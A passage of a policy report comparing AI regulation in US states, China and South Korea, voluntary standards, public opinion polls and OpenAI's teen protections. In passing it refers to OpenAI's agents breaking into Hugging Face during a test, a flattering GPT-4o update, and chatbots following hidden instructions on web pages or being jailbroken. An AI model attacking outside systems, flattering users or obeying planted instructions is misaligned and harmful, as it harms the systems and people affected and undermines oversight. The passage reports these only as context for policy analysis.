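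Deciding which state laws are more protective than a federal law may be difficult. If Congress required developers to report every serious AI break-in within ten days, even if nobody was hurt, New York's 72-hour deadline would be stricter, but its law covers fewer incidents. Congress could let New York keep the shorter deadline for those incidents and apply the federal rule to the rest. Otherwise, courts would have to judge whether the state law was more protective overall.

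SB 53 lets developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of California's if the state's Office of Emergency Services has approved the federal rule as at least as strict. A developer that chooses the federal rule and breaks it also violates California law. The approved rule can be federal guidance that would otherwise be voluntary.

### One national rule or several state laws

Companies argue that a national rule would save them from repeating the same work. In a 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI warned that duplicate state rules would burden smaller developers and help Chinese competitors, which it said were unlikely to obey US state laws. It compared the danger to California's environmental review law, which it blamed for making housing much harder to build.

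That argument is fairly weak for SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Both laws reserve their heaviest duties for companies with large revenues, and New York copied so much of California's law that one framework could probably satisfy both. The argument becomes stronger if states start to limit development itself. A company can send similar reports to ten states at little extra cost, but if ten states set different limits on computing for AI research, it may have to follow the strictest limit everywhere or move its researchers.

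A national rule would also avoid a problem with interstate trade. Developers usually offer the same model across the country, so a California requirement can affect users in Ohio who had no vote on it. Courts can strike down a state law if its burden on interstate trade clearly outweighs its local benefits. A disclosure rule that treats local and outside companies alike should be easier to defend than a limit on research.

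The federal government is also better placed to deal with some of the dangers. Arnold and Llerena point out that states often lack the expertise and resources to handle national security threats. Ro Khanna, a California congressman who opposed SB 1047, still prefers a federal body. He told Mission Local that this body should regulate reinforcement learning, which he blames for the OpenAI incident.

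But Congress has not created such a body or passed a comprehensive AI law. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Brookings describes the approach as starting with transparency so that later rules rest on better evidence. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *Trust but Verify* and expect California's experience to help Congress. They also think the state needs to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, since a law designed to gather evidence is of limited use if officials never hear about an event like the one in July.

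States can usually change their rules faster than Congress, though not as fast as AI changes. SB 53 took effect about a year after it was introduced. If AB 1 takes as long, it will take effect around the end of 2027, almost a year and a half after the Hugging Face break-in. New York lawmakers first passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, so developers will have had 18 months to prepare by the time it takes effect.

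A national minimum standard that states could exceed would let them respond when an incident exposed a gap. It would also address much of the companies' complaint if companies could file a single reporting form with one federal office. A three-year ban on state laws would be much riskier unless Congress passed strong rules at the same time and gave a regulator the power to update them. If the ban began in 2027, states would have to wait until 2030 to fix any gaps in the federal law.

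## Rules in China and South Korea, and voluntary standards

California and New York mostly let developers choose their own safeguards, as long as they disclose those safeguards. China's government lists what a generative AI service must not produce and requires companies to correct models that produce it. South Korea requires developers of the largest models to manage risks throughout the models' lives, but has put off most fines for at least a year. Voluntary standards carry no fines, though laws and contracts can require companies to follow them.

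### China's duty to correct the model

China's main rules for generative AI, translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), have applied since August 2023. They cover any company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, even if it uses someone else's model. Research and internal use are exempt, so the rules would probably not have applied to the test in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

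In China, if a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the company must assess its safety and file details of its algorithm with the government, normally before launch. If an app only calls a model already on file, the company registers the app with a local office instead. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, counted 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps by the end of October (*关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026). Apps must display the name and number of the model they use, so that users can check whether it is on file.

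The company's duties continue after launch. If it discovers illegal content, it must promptly stop producing it, remove it, correct the model through further training or similar measures, and report the content to the authorities. A filter that hides the illegal answer is therefore not enough on its own. The EU's Code of Practice requires reports only of serious incidents, but China's reporting duty has no minimum level of harm.

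The filing system may not keep up with these corrections. The regulator's notice lists only one changed filing for September and October, although more than 1,100 services were already on file. Companies update their models much more often than that, so they probably make most updates without changing their filings.

Officials can inspect a service and ask the company to explain its training data and algorithms. Penalties come mainly from China's existing cybersecurity and data laws. Where those laws do not cover a violation, officials can issue a warning or order a correction. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious.

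### What "safety" covers in China

A Chinese national standard that took effect in November 2025 explains how to measure a service's safety. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The standard lists 31 risks. The first group includes calls to overthrow the socialist system, damage to the country's image and threats to national unity, along with terrorism, violence and pornography. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial violations, harm to individuals, and poor answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

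An appendix suggests how companies should test for these risks and how often they should update the tests.

| Test material | Minimum size | Update at least |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords for finding forbidden content | 10,000 | Every week |
| Questions for checking the model's answers | 2,000 | Every month |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | Every month |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | Every month |

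To pass, a model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample of at least 1,000 questions. It must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it is meant to refuse and at most 5% of the questions it is meant to answer. The questions it is meant to answer include some about China's political system and history, so the model cannot refuse everything political and must discuss these subjects without producing anything on the forbidden list.

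Under political rules, a company has to keep up with new attacks and also revise its political filter when the government changes its position or people start discussing a new event. An answer can become unacceptable overnight even though the model and its users behave as before. The standard therefore requires companies to employ monitoring staff who follow national policy as well as complaints.

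The standard also covers models that run on people's phones, where a company has less control than over a hosted model. The company must send new keyword lists and security fixes when the phone is online, and repeatedly remind users who have not installed a major update. Any company that makes an important change to a model must repeat its internal safety assessment.

A good result on these tests is weak evidence of safety from some other dangers, because the list has no separate category for help with biological weapons or for loss of control. The 90% rule also combines very different failures in one score. The appendix sets a minimum of 20 questions on grossly inaccurate answers in sensitive services, which is 1% of a bank of 2,000. If a company wrote only those 20, its medical chatbot could get every one wrong and lose about one percentage point.

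China is preparing broader standards that cover AI from development to use, partly because of concern that AI could escape human control, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026). The standards have no timetable yet. In its introduction to the existing standard, CSET questions whether officials can enforce the stricter parts, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they replace their models.

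### Labels and human-like chatbots

In addition to these general duties, China has set rules for particular uses of AI. Since September 2025, companies have had to put visible labels on many kinds of AI-generated content and hidden labels in the files themselves. The translated *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (AGORA, 2025) also requires online platforms to check files for hidden labels and tell users when a post is AI-generated. If the label is missing but the platform detects other signs of AI, it must mark the post as suspected AI content. Platforms therefore have to update their detection tools as new image and video generators appear.

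Companies must include information about their labels when they file an algorithm or assess a service's safety. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that officials were enforcing China's AI rules more strictly by October 2026, partly because of the labelling requirements.

China's newest rules apply to services that imitate a person and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as virtual partners. They took effect on 15 July 2026, as Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. A company must assess such a service before launching it or adding related features, and again if new technology changes the service significantly. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists further triggers, including growth to 1 million registered users or 100,000 active users a month. A company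 may therefore have to reassess a growing service even if the model has not changed.

Provincial regulators review the assessments every year and can order a company to repeat one. The rules also forbid companies from pleasing users so much that the users become dependent and their real relationships suffer. A chatbot as flattering as the April 2025 GPT-4o update could break this rule if it had that effect.

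Companies must also introduce safety measures at the same time as the features they apply to, according to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the Chinese rules, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The rules exclude educational services without continuing emotional interaction, so they would not cover an ordinary homework chatbot. If a similar duty did apply, the homework developer could not have switched on web browsing before it had a filter for web pages.

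The fines specific to these rules are too small to matter much to a large company. They reach 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) in serious cases and 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. But officials can also order a company to stop the service, and app stores must refuse or remove apps that break the rules.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, along with a decree that fills in much of the detail. A US government guide, the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, distinguishes the duties for very large models from those for high-impact AI. The criteria for very large models include more than 10^26 computing operations in training (the same figure California uses), the use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad effect on fundamental rights.

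Article 32 requires developers of these models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. They must also set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

A developer that gives one of these models control of a web browser would have to test how often the model follows hidden instructions on web pages and add suitable limits. In setting up its incident system, the developer would need to decide who receives reports of an attack and who can switch the browser off. After an attack, staff would use what they had learned to correct the original assessment.

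High-impact AI is used in areas such as health care, hiring and lending, where mistakes could seriously affect people. A company that offers it needs a risk management plan, human oversight and records of its safety measures, even if the underlying model is small. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* points out that one system can fall under both sets of duties.

A foreign company without a Korean office must also appoint a local representative if it has at least 1 million daily users in the country or enough revenue. This gives officials someone to contact about a model run from abroad.

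Companies asked the government to suspend the duties. The ministry refused but promised to enforce them flexibly (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). The duties are already law, but until at least 22 January 2027 the ministry will generally investigate or impose fines only after serious social harm, such as a death or a human rights violation.

Even then, the largest fine will be 30 million won, or about $20,000. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists disobeying a corrective order and refusing an inspection among the violations that can lead to a fine. A developer with a poor risk assessment would normally be ordered to improve it, and would be fined only if it ignored the order.

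IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the decree weakens the act by delaying its consequences and narrowing its reach. It quotes official documents that compare the effect of the grace period to a "regulatory moratorium". It was reasonable for the ministry to give companies time to understand a new law, and it has opened a help desk and published guidance. But it could have kept investigating without fining anyone, and putting off most investigations has made it harder to learn how companies manage risks before someone is seriously hurt.

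### Repeated review in voluntary standards

Companies in any country can also use standards to organise their risk management. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and added a companion profile for generative AI in July 2024 (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*).

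The framework has four functions. Govern covers responsibilities and policies, Map covers how people use a system and whom it could harm, Measure covers testing, and Manage covers decisions about what to fix. Companies move back and forth between these functions as a product changes. The generative AI profile applies them to 12 risks, including confabulation, NIST's term for false information that a model presents confidently. The online guide *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile* lists all 12.

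ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for a company's AI management system, meaning the people, policies and procedures it uses to control its AI. The company makes a plan, carries it out, checks the results and corrects what went wrong. It must reassess risks at planned intervals and when it makes significant changes, and its senior managers must regularly review whether the system works. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, another online guide, describes the standard as a certifiable complement to NIST's framework. An outside auditor can certify the company, usually for three years, and returns each year for a smaller audit.

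### Invented medical advice through one cycle

Suppose a company runs a health chatbot that sometimes invents the dose of a medicine. Under Govern, the company authorizes its chief pharmacist to switch off answers about doses and sets a limit of one dangerous answer in 10,000. Under Map, staff study who asks these questions and find that young children are at the greatest risk, because a small error can be a large overdose for them.

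Under Measure, pharmacists check 1,000 answers and find 12 dangerous ones. If people ask 200,000 questions about doses each month, this rate would produce about 2,400 dangerous answers. Under Manage, the company makes the chatbot consult official leaflets before it answers. A new test finds 3 dangerous answers in 1,000, which is still 30 times the limit.

Even with no errors in 1,000 answers, the true error rate could be as high as about 3 in 1,000. The company would need roughly 30,000 error-free answers to be reasonably confident that it had met its limit. It decides to have the chatbot link to the leaflets instead of giving doses.

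Two months later, a pharmacist reports that the chatbot is giving doses again. The supplier has updated the underlying model, and the new version follows the company's standing instructions less reliably. The company adds a filter that blocks doses. It also starts running its dosage test after every model update, and it returns to Map to record these updates as a source of risk.

An auditor later checks the company against ISO/IEC 42001 and finds that the pharmacist's report waited nine days in an inbox nobody was watching. The company assigns someone to monitor the inbox, and the following year the auditor checks that this person answers reports promptly. This problem with how the company handled reports was separate from the chatbot fault that the dosage test revealed, and it would have delayed the next repair as well.

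Standards also go out of date. The online guide *NIST AI 600-1* notes that the generative AI profile has not changed since July 2024 and does not cover AI agents. If the health chatbot began ordering medicines for patients, the company would have to work out many of the new risks without guidance from the profile.

### How voluntary standards gain legal force

A legislature or regulator can make a standard binding by requiring companies to follow it. China's labelling rules require companies to follow mandatory national standards, and Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025) reports that the regulator published a mandatory labelling standard along with the rules.

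A standard can also become the usual way to satisfy a broader duty. The Chinese safety standard with the 31 risks is formally a recommendation, but the Interim Measures require a safety assessment, and SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, explains that an earlier version of the standard gave clear criteria for that assessment. A company that used another method would have to persuade officials that its method was good enough. Harmonised standards will have a similar role under the EU AI Act, while SB 53 requires large developers only to explain how they incorporate standards into their frameworks.

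Some laws reward companies for following a standard. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows NIST's generative AI profile or a similar framework. The law refers to the most recent version of the profile, so the practices expected of companies can change without a new vote in the Texas legislature. The drawback is that unelected standard-setters can change the law's practical effect. A law that named only the 2024 edition would be more predictable but would go out of date.

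Contracts can turn a voluntary standard into an obligation much faster. A hospital could require the health chatbot's supplier to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and repeat the dosage test after each update. If the supplier skipped a test, the hospital could end the contract or claim compensation, even though no law required the test.

A court can also consider a standard when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. Following the standard would help the company's case but would not guarantee a win, especially if the company knew of a danger the standard did not cover. Regulators may use standards similarly. KPMG's *NIST Draft Cybersecurity Framework for AI* (2026) suggests that another voluntary NIST document, on cybersecurity for AI, could become a benchmark for judging whether companies were diligent.

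### Orders, statutory duties and certificates

If the health chatbot were available in China, officials could treat invented doses as harmful false information and, without waiting for an injury, order the company to correct the model or suspend the service. In South Korea, the company would have to manage the danger if the chatbot counted as high-impact AI, but the ministry would probably not investigate during the grace period unless someone suffered serious harm. A company that had only a certificate for a voluntary standard would have to follow its own procedures, but an auditor might not notice a failure until the next visit.

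A direct order can work fastest and gives the company a clear task. However, the government also decides what counts as unsafe, and in China it can use this power to remove political criticism as well as dangerous dosage advice. In South Korea, a ministry can update technical details by decree without the legislature amending the law. The ministry has also used its discretion to delay enforcement, so how demanding the duty is depends on officials.

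Certificates are easier to use across borders, and a customer can demand one where no AI law exists. But certifying a company's process does not show that its model is safe. The health company could set a limit of one dangerous answer in 100, record every test and correct every missed deadline. It might still keep its certificate while thousands of people received bad advice, because the auditor mainly checks how the company manages risk rather than repeating its medical tests.

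It makes sense to certify a company's processes rather than the model itself, because the next update could change the model's answers and leave its certificate out of date. A good process gives the company a way to notice the change and respond. But a process certificate does not prove that the chatbot is safe, so a hospital should also ask for recent test results for the exact version it plans to use, and for new results whenever that version changes.

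## What the public expects and how developers respond

A hospital can ask for new test results before it signs a contract for a chatbot, but most individuals have no contract to negotiate, so developers learn what they want through complaints, news stories, watchdog groups and elections. Surveys clearly show that most Americans want tighter control of AI, but they provide much less information about which safeguards people want or what they would give up for them.

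### Opinion polls on AI

Several pollsters asked American adults about AI in 2026. Navigator Research, a progressive polling group, published *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 people for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). YouGov ran its poll with *The Economist*.

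| Poll | Date in 2026 | Subject | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research | October | Amount of regulation | 66% want more, 12% want less |
| Ortutay and Sanders | September | Speed of AI development | 64% "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | Confidence in the US government "to regulate use of AI effectively" | 67% have little or none |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | Confidence in US companies "to develop and use AI responsibly" | 59% have little or none |
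| YouGov | 13–16 February | Trust in AI | 58% trust it little or not at all |

In Navigator's polls, support for more regulation rose six points from December 2025, and majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans were in favor. Navigator's politics could have influenced its questions, but The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* describes another survey in which 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said it had done too much.

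CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not halt it.

The figures on trust are harder to turn into policy. If about two-thirds of adults want more regulation and about two-thirds doubt that the government can regulate AI well, at least about a third must hold both views. The doubts may partly reflect who is in office, since Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that Democrats have become more doubtful than Republicans. In Navigator's poll, people most trusted experts outside government and industry to regulate AI. These experts need a company's permission, or a law granting them access, to examine an unreleased model.

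Common Sense Media, a group that rates technology for families, reported in March 2026 that children were more optimistic about AI than their parents but that both considered AI safety important. A 16-year-old who considers safety important might still object to a parent receiving alerts about private conversations.

### Users and the wider public

Americans are using chatbots more but still distrust AI. The share of adults who told Pew they use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, although the question changed from whether they had ever used one to whether they ever use one. YouGov found that 63% had used some form of AI but only 23% used it regularly.

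Navigator found that even AI's heaviest users wanted more regulation, which suggests that the growth in chatbot use doesn't show that customers are satisfied with companies' safeguards. Someone may use a chatbot because it saves time, or because a school or employer expects it, and still want stronger rules. Usage figures also leave out the half of American adults who do not use chatbots.

Teenagers also use chatbots in ways that worried adults might not want. Ortutay (2026), in *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide*, cites a 2025 Common Sense Media study in which more than 70% of American teenagers had turned to chatbots for companionship, a use that parents and child development experts have specifically warned about. A developer that gave its young users more of what they used most would go against those warnings.

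### Safety, freedom and privacy

OpenAI's chief executive acknowledged in September 2025 that some of the company's principles conflict. Altman (2025) argues in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that adults should be able to use ChatGPT much as they like, including for help writing a story that depicts a suicide. He puts safety first for teenagers and says ChatGPT should not discuss suicide with them, even in fiction. He also wants conversations with AI to have legal protection like those with a doctor, but OpenAI's automated systems look for serious misuse, and staff may read conversations that suggest a threat to someone's life.

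OpenAI applies different rules to adults and teenagers, so it has to estimate which users are teenagers. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that its age-prediction system considers how long an account has existed, when and how its owner uses ChatGPT, and the age the owner gave. When the system is unsure, it applies the teenage settings. An adult can remove them by sending a selfie to Persona, an outside company that checks ages.

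Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 100,000 are under 18. If the system recognises 90% of the teenagers and mistakes 5% of the adults for teenagers, it gives the teenage settings to 90,000 teenagers and 45,000 adults. A third of the people with those settings are therefore adults, who must accept the limits or give up some privacy to remove them. The other 10,000 teenagers get the adult version. A stricter system would find more teenagers but inconvenience more adults.

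Reuters' *OpenAI introduces global age prediction feature on ChatGPT to identify minor accounts* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced age prediction as it prepared to allow adult content. Predicting users' ages could let OpenAI refuse fewer requests from adults while protecting teenagers more. But allowing adult content also makes mistakes more serious, because a 15-year-old mistaken for an adult could see material that ChatGPT previously refused to show anyone.

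### How expectations reach developers

Complaints can change a product within days if users notice the fault and dislike it. The clearest example is from April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users. There is less evidence that users force changes by leaving. ChatGPT's weekly users roughly doubled after that update, passing 1 billion by September 2026, by OpenAI's count. Some people may have cancelled over safety, but not enough to stop the growth.

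Business customers have more bargaining power, but their contracts are rarely public, so outsiders usually can't tell what the customers asked for. What they want can also conflict with safety. For example, some of Anthropic's customers objected to the company storing data to detect misuse.

News stories and watchdog reports are most effective when they describe a failure that readers can picture. Ortutay describes a 2025 investigation in which researchers posed as vulnerable 13-year-olds. ChatGPT usually warned them against risky behaviour but then gave detailed plans for drug use and extreme dieting, and it would write a suicide letter to their parents if asked. A parent or official can ask the company whether it has fixed those answers. However, lawsuits and official inquiries often come at about the same time as these reports, so it is hard to tell which led to a change.

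Staff can reveal problems that outsiders would not see. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) links to its report on David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI and called the company's culture broken. Robinson said he had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for new models. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures, but this reply does not show that his resignation changed any of them.

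Elections affect developers more slowly, through the laws that new politicians pass. Uuk cites a *Financial Times* report that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because, according to voter surveys, people were concerned about AI and data centres. European officials hoped this would make a global agreement on AI more likely. But people who vote against data centres because of their electricity use are not asking for better filters, and the new Congress has not yet passed any laws.

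### OpenAI's protections for teenagers

OpenAI repeatedly changed ChatGPT's protections for teenagers between September 2025 and October 2026. The table lists the main changes and the circumstances of each.

| Date | Change | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Parental controls | A lawsuit over a teenager's death, and talks with two state attorneys general |
| December 2025 | Updated rules on how the model should treat under-18s | Growing pressure over teenagers' use of chatbots |
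| January 2026 | Automatic age prediction | Plans to allow adult content |
| July 2026 | Alerts to parents if OpenAI closes a teenager's account over violence | Advice from Moonshot, which works to prevent online violence |
| August 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens | Several lawsuits over harm to young people |
| October 2026 | Tighter limits on information about violence and weapons | A watchdog's poor rating three weeks earlier |

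The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI before it introduced its first parental controls, according to The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT's new parental controls* (2025). OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes how they work. Once a parent and a teenager agree to link their accounts, ChatGPT reduces graphic and sexual content for the teenager. The parent can also set quiet hours or switch off image generation. When the system detects signs of possible self-harm, trained staff review the case and alert the parent if they find acute distress.

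These controls protected only families who set them up. Torney and Radesky argue in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that parental controls do not help most families because people do not understand or adopt them. Age prediction was an important improvement because it applied some protections without a parent's help.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced broader default protections for users aged 13 to 17. The chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. OpenAI added alerts to parents about eating disorders and a setting that starts new chats in Study mode at chosen hours. Study mode guides pupils through a problem step by step. OpenAI also began publishing the results of tests for under-18s in its safety reports, so outsiders can compare one model with the next.

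OpenAI attributes the design of these protections to expert advice and research on child development. Outside pressure could still have affected the timing, because a lawsuit can influence how soon a company builds what experts recommend. Curry (2025), in *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*, and ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) both describe OpenAI as under scrutiny when it made its changes. However, the timing alone cannot show which changes OpenAI would have made without that scrutiny.

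OpenAI also has a commercial reason to make ChatGPT acceptable to parents and schools. Ortutay notes that the homework features could help the company bring its product into more schools. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) compares keeping teenagers away from AI to keeping an earlier generation off the internet.

### An outside test of ChatGPT for Teens

*ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, compares ChatGPT before and after the new protections, using more than 4,000 prompts. Testers first ran the prompts in July and early August. After the launch, they confirmed that their accounts had the new version and ran the same prompts again.

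ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual role-play, but other protections failed. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent received an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. ChatGPT also failed to direct the user to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where it should have. A teenager could delete a short tag from the message box to leave the study hours set by a parent.

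The tests also exposed a weakness in age prediction. Accounts that testers had registered as adults never switched to the teenage version, even after a tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. The institute rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and warned that it could give parents false confidence.

OpenAI disputes the findings. According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), the company said that testers might have finished most of their work before the parental controls were fully active. This could explain some of the missing alerts, but it explains the missed crisis referrals less well, because ChatGPT should direct a teenager to help whether or not a parent has linked an account.

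The institute found that some protections had worsened since the launch, but the teenage version may not be the only cause. OpenAI also replaced ChatGPT's default model in August, and the new model did worse on self-harm in OpenAI's own tests. If the switch happened between the institute's two rounds of testing, it could explain part of the decline. OpenAI needs to know the cause to choose the right fix.

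Common Sense Media has worked with OpenAI and receives money from it. In 2025, Torney, who directs its AI programmes, called the parental controls "a good starting point". Despite these ties, the institute published a severe review and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it is safer. The disagreement would be easier to settle if OpenAI published how often its alerts fail and how long they take to reach parents.

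### The October limits on violence

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced further restrictions and promised a regular Community Safety Report on violence prevention. In *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, Constantin (2026) reports that teenagers will no longer get practical information about weapons or security systems, even if a question looks harmless. Users of all ages will get less detailed answers about earlier mass attacks and their perpetrators. ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation if someone appears to be fixating on violence.

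The new limits are another example of how more protection can mean more refusals. A journalist checking how an attacker obtained a weapon may get no answer, because the limits apply regardless of why someone asks. People can still ask how an attack affected its victims and how to recognise warning signs.

OpenAI also disclosed that it had referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement between July and September. Bot Mutiny points out that the company gave no breakdown by outcome or country and no figure for an earlier quarter. The total does not show how many referrals prevented violence or how many sent police to an innocent person's home.

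The first Community Safety Report is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026, with updates every six months. OpenAI has promised anonymised examples and relevant data. Counts of ended conversations, closed accounts and successful appeals would help people judge how well the measures protect users and how much they reduce privacy.

### Grok's sexualised images

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is part of the social network X, so a user can make a fake image of someone and publish it immediately. In August 2025, xAI launched an image generator with a "spicy mode" for sexual content, according to TechCrunch's *‘Among the worst we’ve seen’*.

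By late January 2026, xAI was under investigation over the spread of explicit AI images of women and children. Common Sense Media (2026) rated Grok unsafe for teenagers, citing weak safeguards and poor identification of users under 18. TechCrunch reported that paying subscribers could still edit photographs of real people to remove their clothes or put them in sexual positions. Limiting a tool to subscribers reduces the number of people who can misuse it but does not protect the people whose photographs subscribers edit.

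The EU went further. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Cooley explains that the ban covers apps built for this purpose. It also covers a general image generator if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without significant technical changes and the provider lacks adequate safeguards to prevent this.

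Those safeguards must also correct misuse that the provider observes or that others report, so a filter that worked at release is not enough. If users discover that an image editor refuses to undress someone but will make a swimsuit transparent, the provider must close the gap once it learns of it, and should test similar wording. The law does not set a maximum failure rate, so regulators and courts will have to decide what "reliably" preventing such images means.

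The ban is narrower for deployers. A company that uses someone else's image generator breaks the ban only if it uses the generator to make the banned material. Unlike the rules for high-risk AI, the ban does not exempt systems already on the market.

The order of events suggests that the Grok scandal contributed to the ban. The European Commission proposed the AI Omnibus in November 2025 as a set of simplification measures. By the time lawmakers adopted it in June 2026, after the scandal, it included a new prohibition that closely matched the problem. This sequence does not show how much the scandal contributed, since other "nudifier" apps had existed for years. The scandal probably affected the timing most, because lawmakers were already amending the AI Act and could add a ban without starting a separate law.

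### Whether public pressure favours visible harms

One objection to relying on public pressure is that it directs attention to harms people can easily picture, such as a fake nude image of a real person or a teenager's death. The theft of model weights has no identifiable victim until someone uses them. Companies and politicians may therefore act on familiar harms first, even if a less familiar one could hurt far more people.

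The AI Omnibus supports this objection. It added a ban on sexual deepfakes while postponing the rules for AI in hiring and education. Lawmakers had other reasons for the delay, but the people who lost protection were much less visible, so a similar outcry was unlikely.

But some of the strongest safeguards protect against the dangers least familiar to the public. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, safeguards against biological misuse took far longer to break than those against other harmful content. Expert concern and companies' own safety frameworks are more likely explanations for this gap than public demand, since few users complain that a chatbot might help someone make a weapon.

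The public also cares about unfamiliar risks. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten American adults want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. That poll followed the Hugging Face break-in, which may have made the danger easier to imagine. But according to The Next Web, nearly two-thirds of the people in Pew's February survey already thought AI was advancing too quickly, about the same share as in September.

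Developers cannot tell what to change just from the public's wish for human control. A parent can notice a missing alert and complain about it, but hardly anyone outside a company can check whether its monitoring covers every test. Public pressure is therefore better at getting a specific problem fixed than at finding weaknesses nobody has reported.

Public pressure can also favour visible safeguards over effective ones. A company can advertise an alert system as soon as it launches, but only careful testing reveals how many alerts fail to arrive. The protections for teenagers improved after 2025 partly because outsiders kept testing them and publishing the failures. Developers would face similar pressure over less visible risks if independent evaluators had regular access and could publish their findings in plain language.

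## Laws on chatbots and children

OpenAI can weaken its protections for teenagers at any time, and its rivals do not have to copy them. US states have begun to require similar protections from every company that offers a companion chatbot. These chatbots hold continuing, human-like conversations and may form a relationship with the user. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that twelve states had passed such laws by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii had already taken effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills introduced in 37 states during the year.

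### Duties common to the state laws

All twelve laws require companies to tell users clearly that they are talking to AI. They also require a crisis protocol, a procedure for recognising users who mention suicide or self-harm and directing them to help, such as a crisis hotline. Most also require protections for minors, including measures against sexual content and emotional manipulation, and tools that let parents manage privacy and screen time.

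A company can do most of the work on disclosure once, by building a notice into the chatbot and checking after each update that it still appears. A crisis protocol needs much more upkeep. Teenagers adopt new slang, sometimes to get past filters, so software that recognised most suicidal messages last year may miss more of them now. An update to the model can also change how the chatbot replies to them.

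Oregon's law requires companies to use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how a chatbot intervenes further if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources. When clinical advice changes, a company may have to revise its protocol even if the chatbot stays the same.

Most states ask for reasonable measures to prevent harmful output, but Tobey and colleagues point out that Connecticut forbids offering minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. A company with good filters might still break that law if a well-known jailbreak got past them.

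### California's SB 243

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by keeping up a relationship over several conversations. It excludes customer service bots, simple voice assistants and video game characters that can talk only about the game.

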